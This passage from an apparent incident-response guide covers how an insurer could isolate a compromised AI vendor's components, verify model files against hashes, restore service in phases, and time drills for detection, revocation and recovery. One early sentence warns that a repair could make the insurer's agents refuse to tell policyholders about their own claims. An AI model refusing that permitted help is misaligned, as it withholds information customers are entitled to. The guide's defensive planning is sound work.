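The first three conditions resemble CISA's requirements for Orion and Ivanti. CISA also had agencies keep looking for intruders on connected systems while the Ivanti product was off. The fourth condition follows Meghnagi and colleagues, who warn that repairing an AI system can change its behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. For example, a new instruction against revealing claim details might make the insurer's agents refuse to tell policyholders about their own claims.

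SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or had only found no evidence of tampering. The commander should ask the vendor the same question. Comparing the model's files with hashes the vendor kept elsewhere gives much stronger evidence than searching incomplete logs.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and leaders' approval at important stages. The insurer could bring the email server back for two agents, with every message held for approval, and add the other agents after a week. A false alarm needs fewer precautions, so once the vendor had explained the router fault, the commander could check the explanation, repeat the fixed test and restore the model the same day. The insurer should never restore a server whose own author planted the malicious code. If an honest maker can't meet the conditions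 within 30 days, the insurer should make the fallback permanent or choose another supplier.

### What to time in a drill

| Measure | When the clock starts and stops | Pass mark for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From a planted warning sign until a person responds | 60 minutes, at any hour |
| Decision | From the response until somebody orders or rejects a cut | 15 minutes |
| Locating every use | From the order until the list is complete | 60 minutes, with every planted copy on it |
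| Revocation | From the order until the issuer refuses every old credential | 60 minutes |
| Verified removal | From the order until the component has stayed away through a restart and a full day | 36 hours |
| Restored service | From the order until the fallback does 80% of the usual work | 4 hours, or 1 hour for roadside assistance |

The first target comes from SANS, which asks whether an attack at 2 a.m. on a Saturday would get anyone paged within the hour. The one-hour target for revocation leaves a margin, since the LiteLLM thieves began testing stolen cloud keys about four and a half hours after the theft. The other targets are judgement calls, and a hospital or a small shop would choose different ones.

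To test the search, the organiser can hide five harmless copies of a server where the team doesn't expect them. If the team finds four of the five along with 36 real copies, it has probably found about 80% of the real ones, which suggests there are 45 in total and nine are still missing. The estimate is rough because five is a small sample, but even one missed copy is a failure. The organiser should use test credentials and be able to stop the drill if it disrupts real customers.

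The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and hands-on drills that measure response times. The insurer could also actually cut off one important component every six months and rotate all its credentials once a year. It should repeat the relevant drill after it changes a vendor or loses the person who maintained the dependency record. SANS suggests rehearsing two serious incidents in the same week, which would show whether both plans rely on the same engineer.

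A drill passes only if the team meets every target without help from whoever wrote the runbook. If it fails, someone must be responsible for fixing the problem and repeating the failed part within a month. The accountancy practice with twelve staff needs only one page listing its components, the passwords to revoke and telephone numbers. Twice a year, a partner who didn't write the page could use it to disconnect the calendar server, confirm that the old token no longer works, and book the next morning's meetings by hand.
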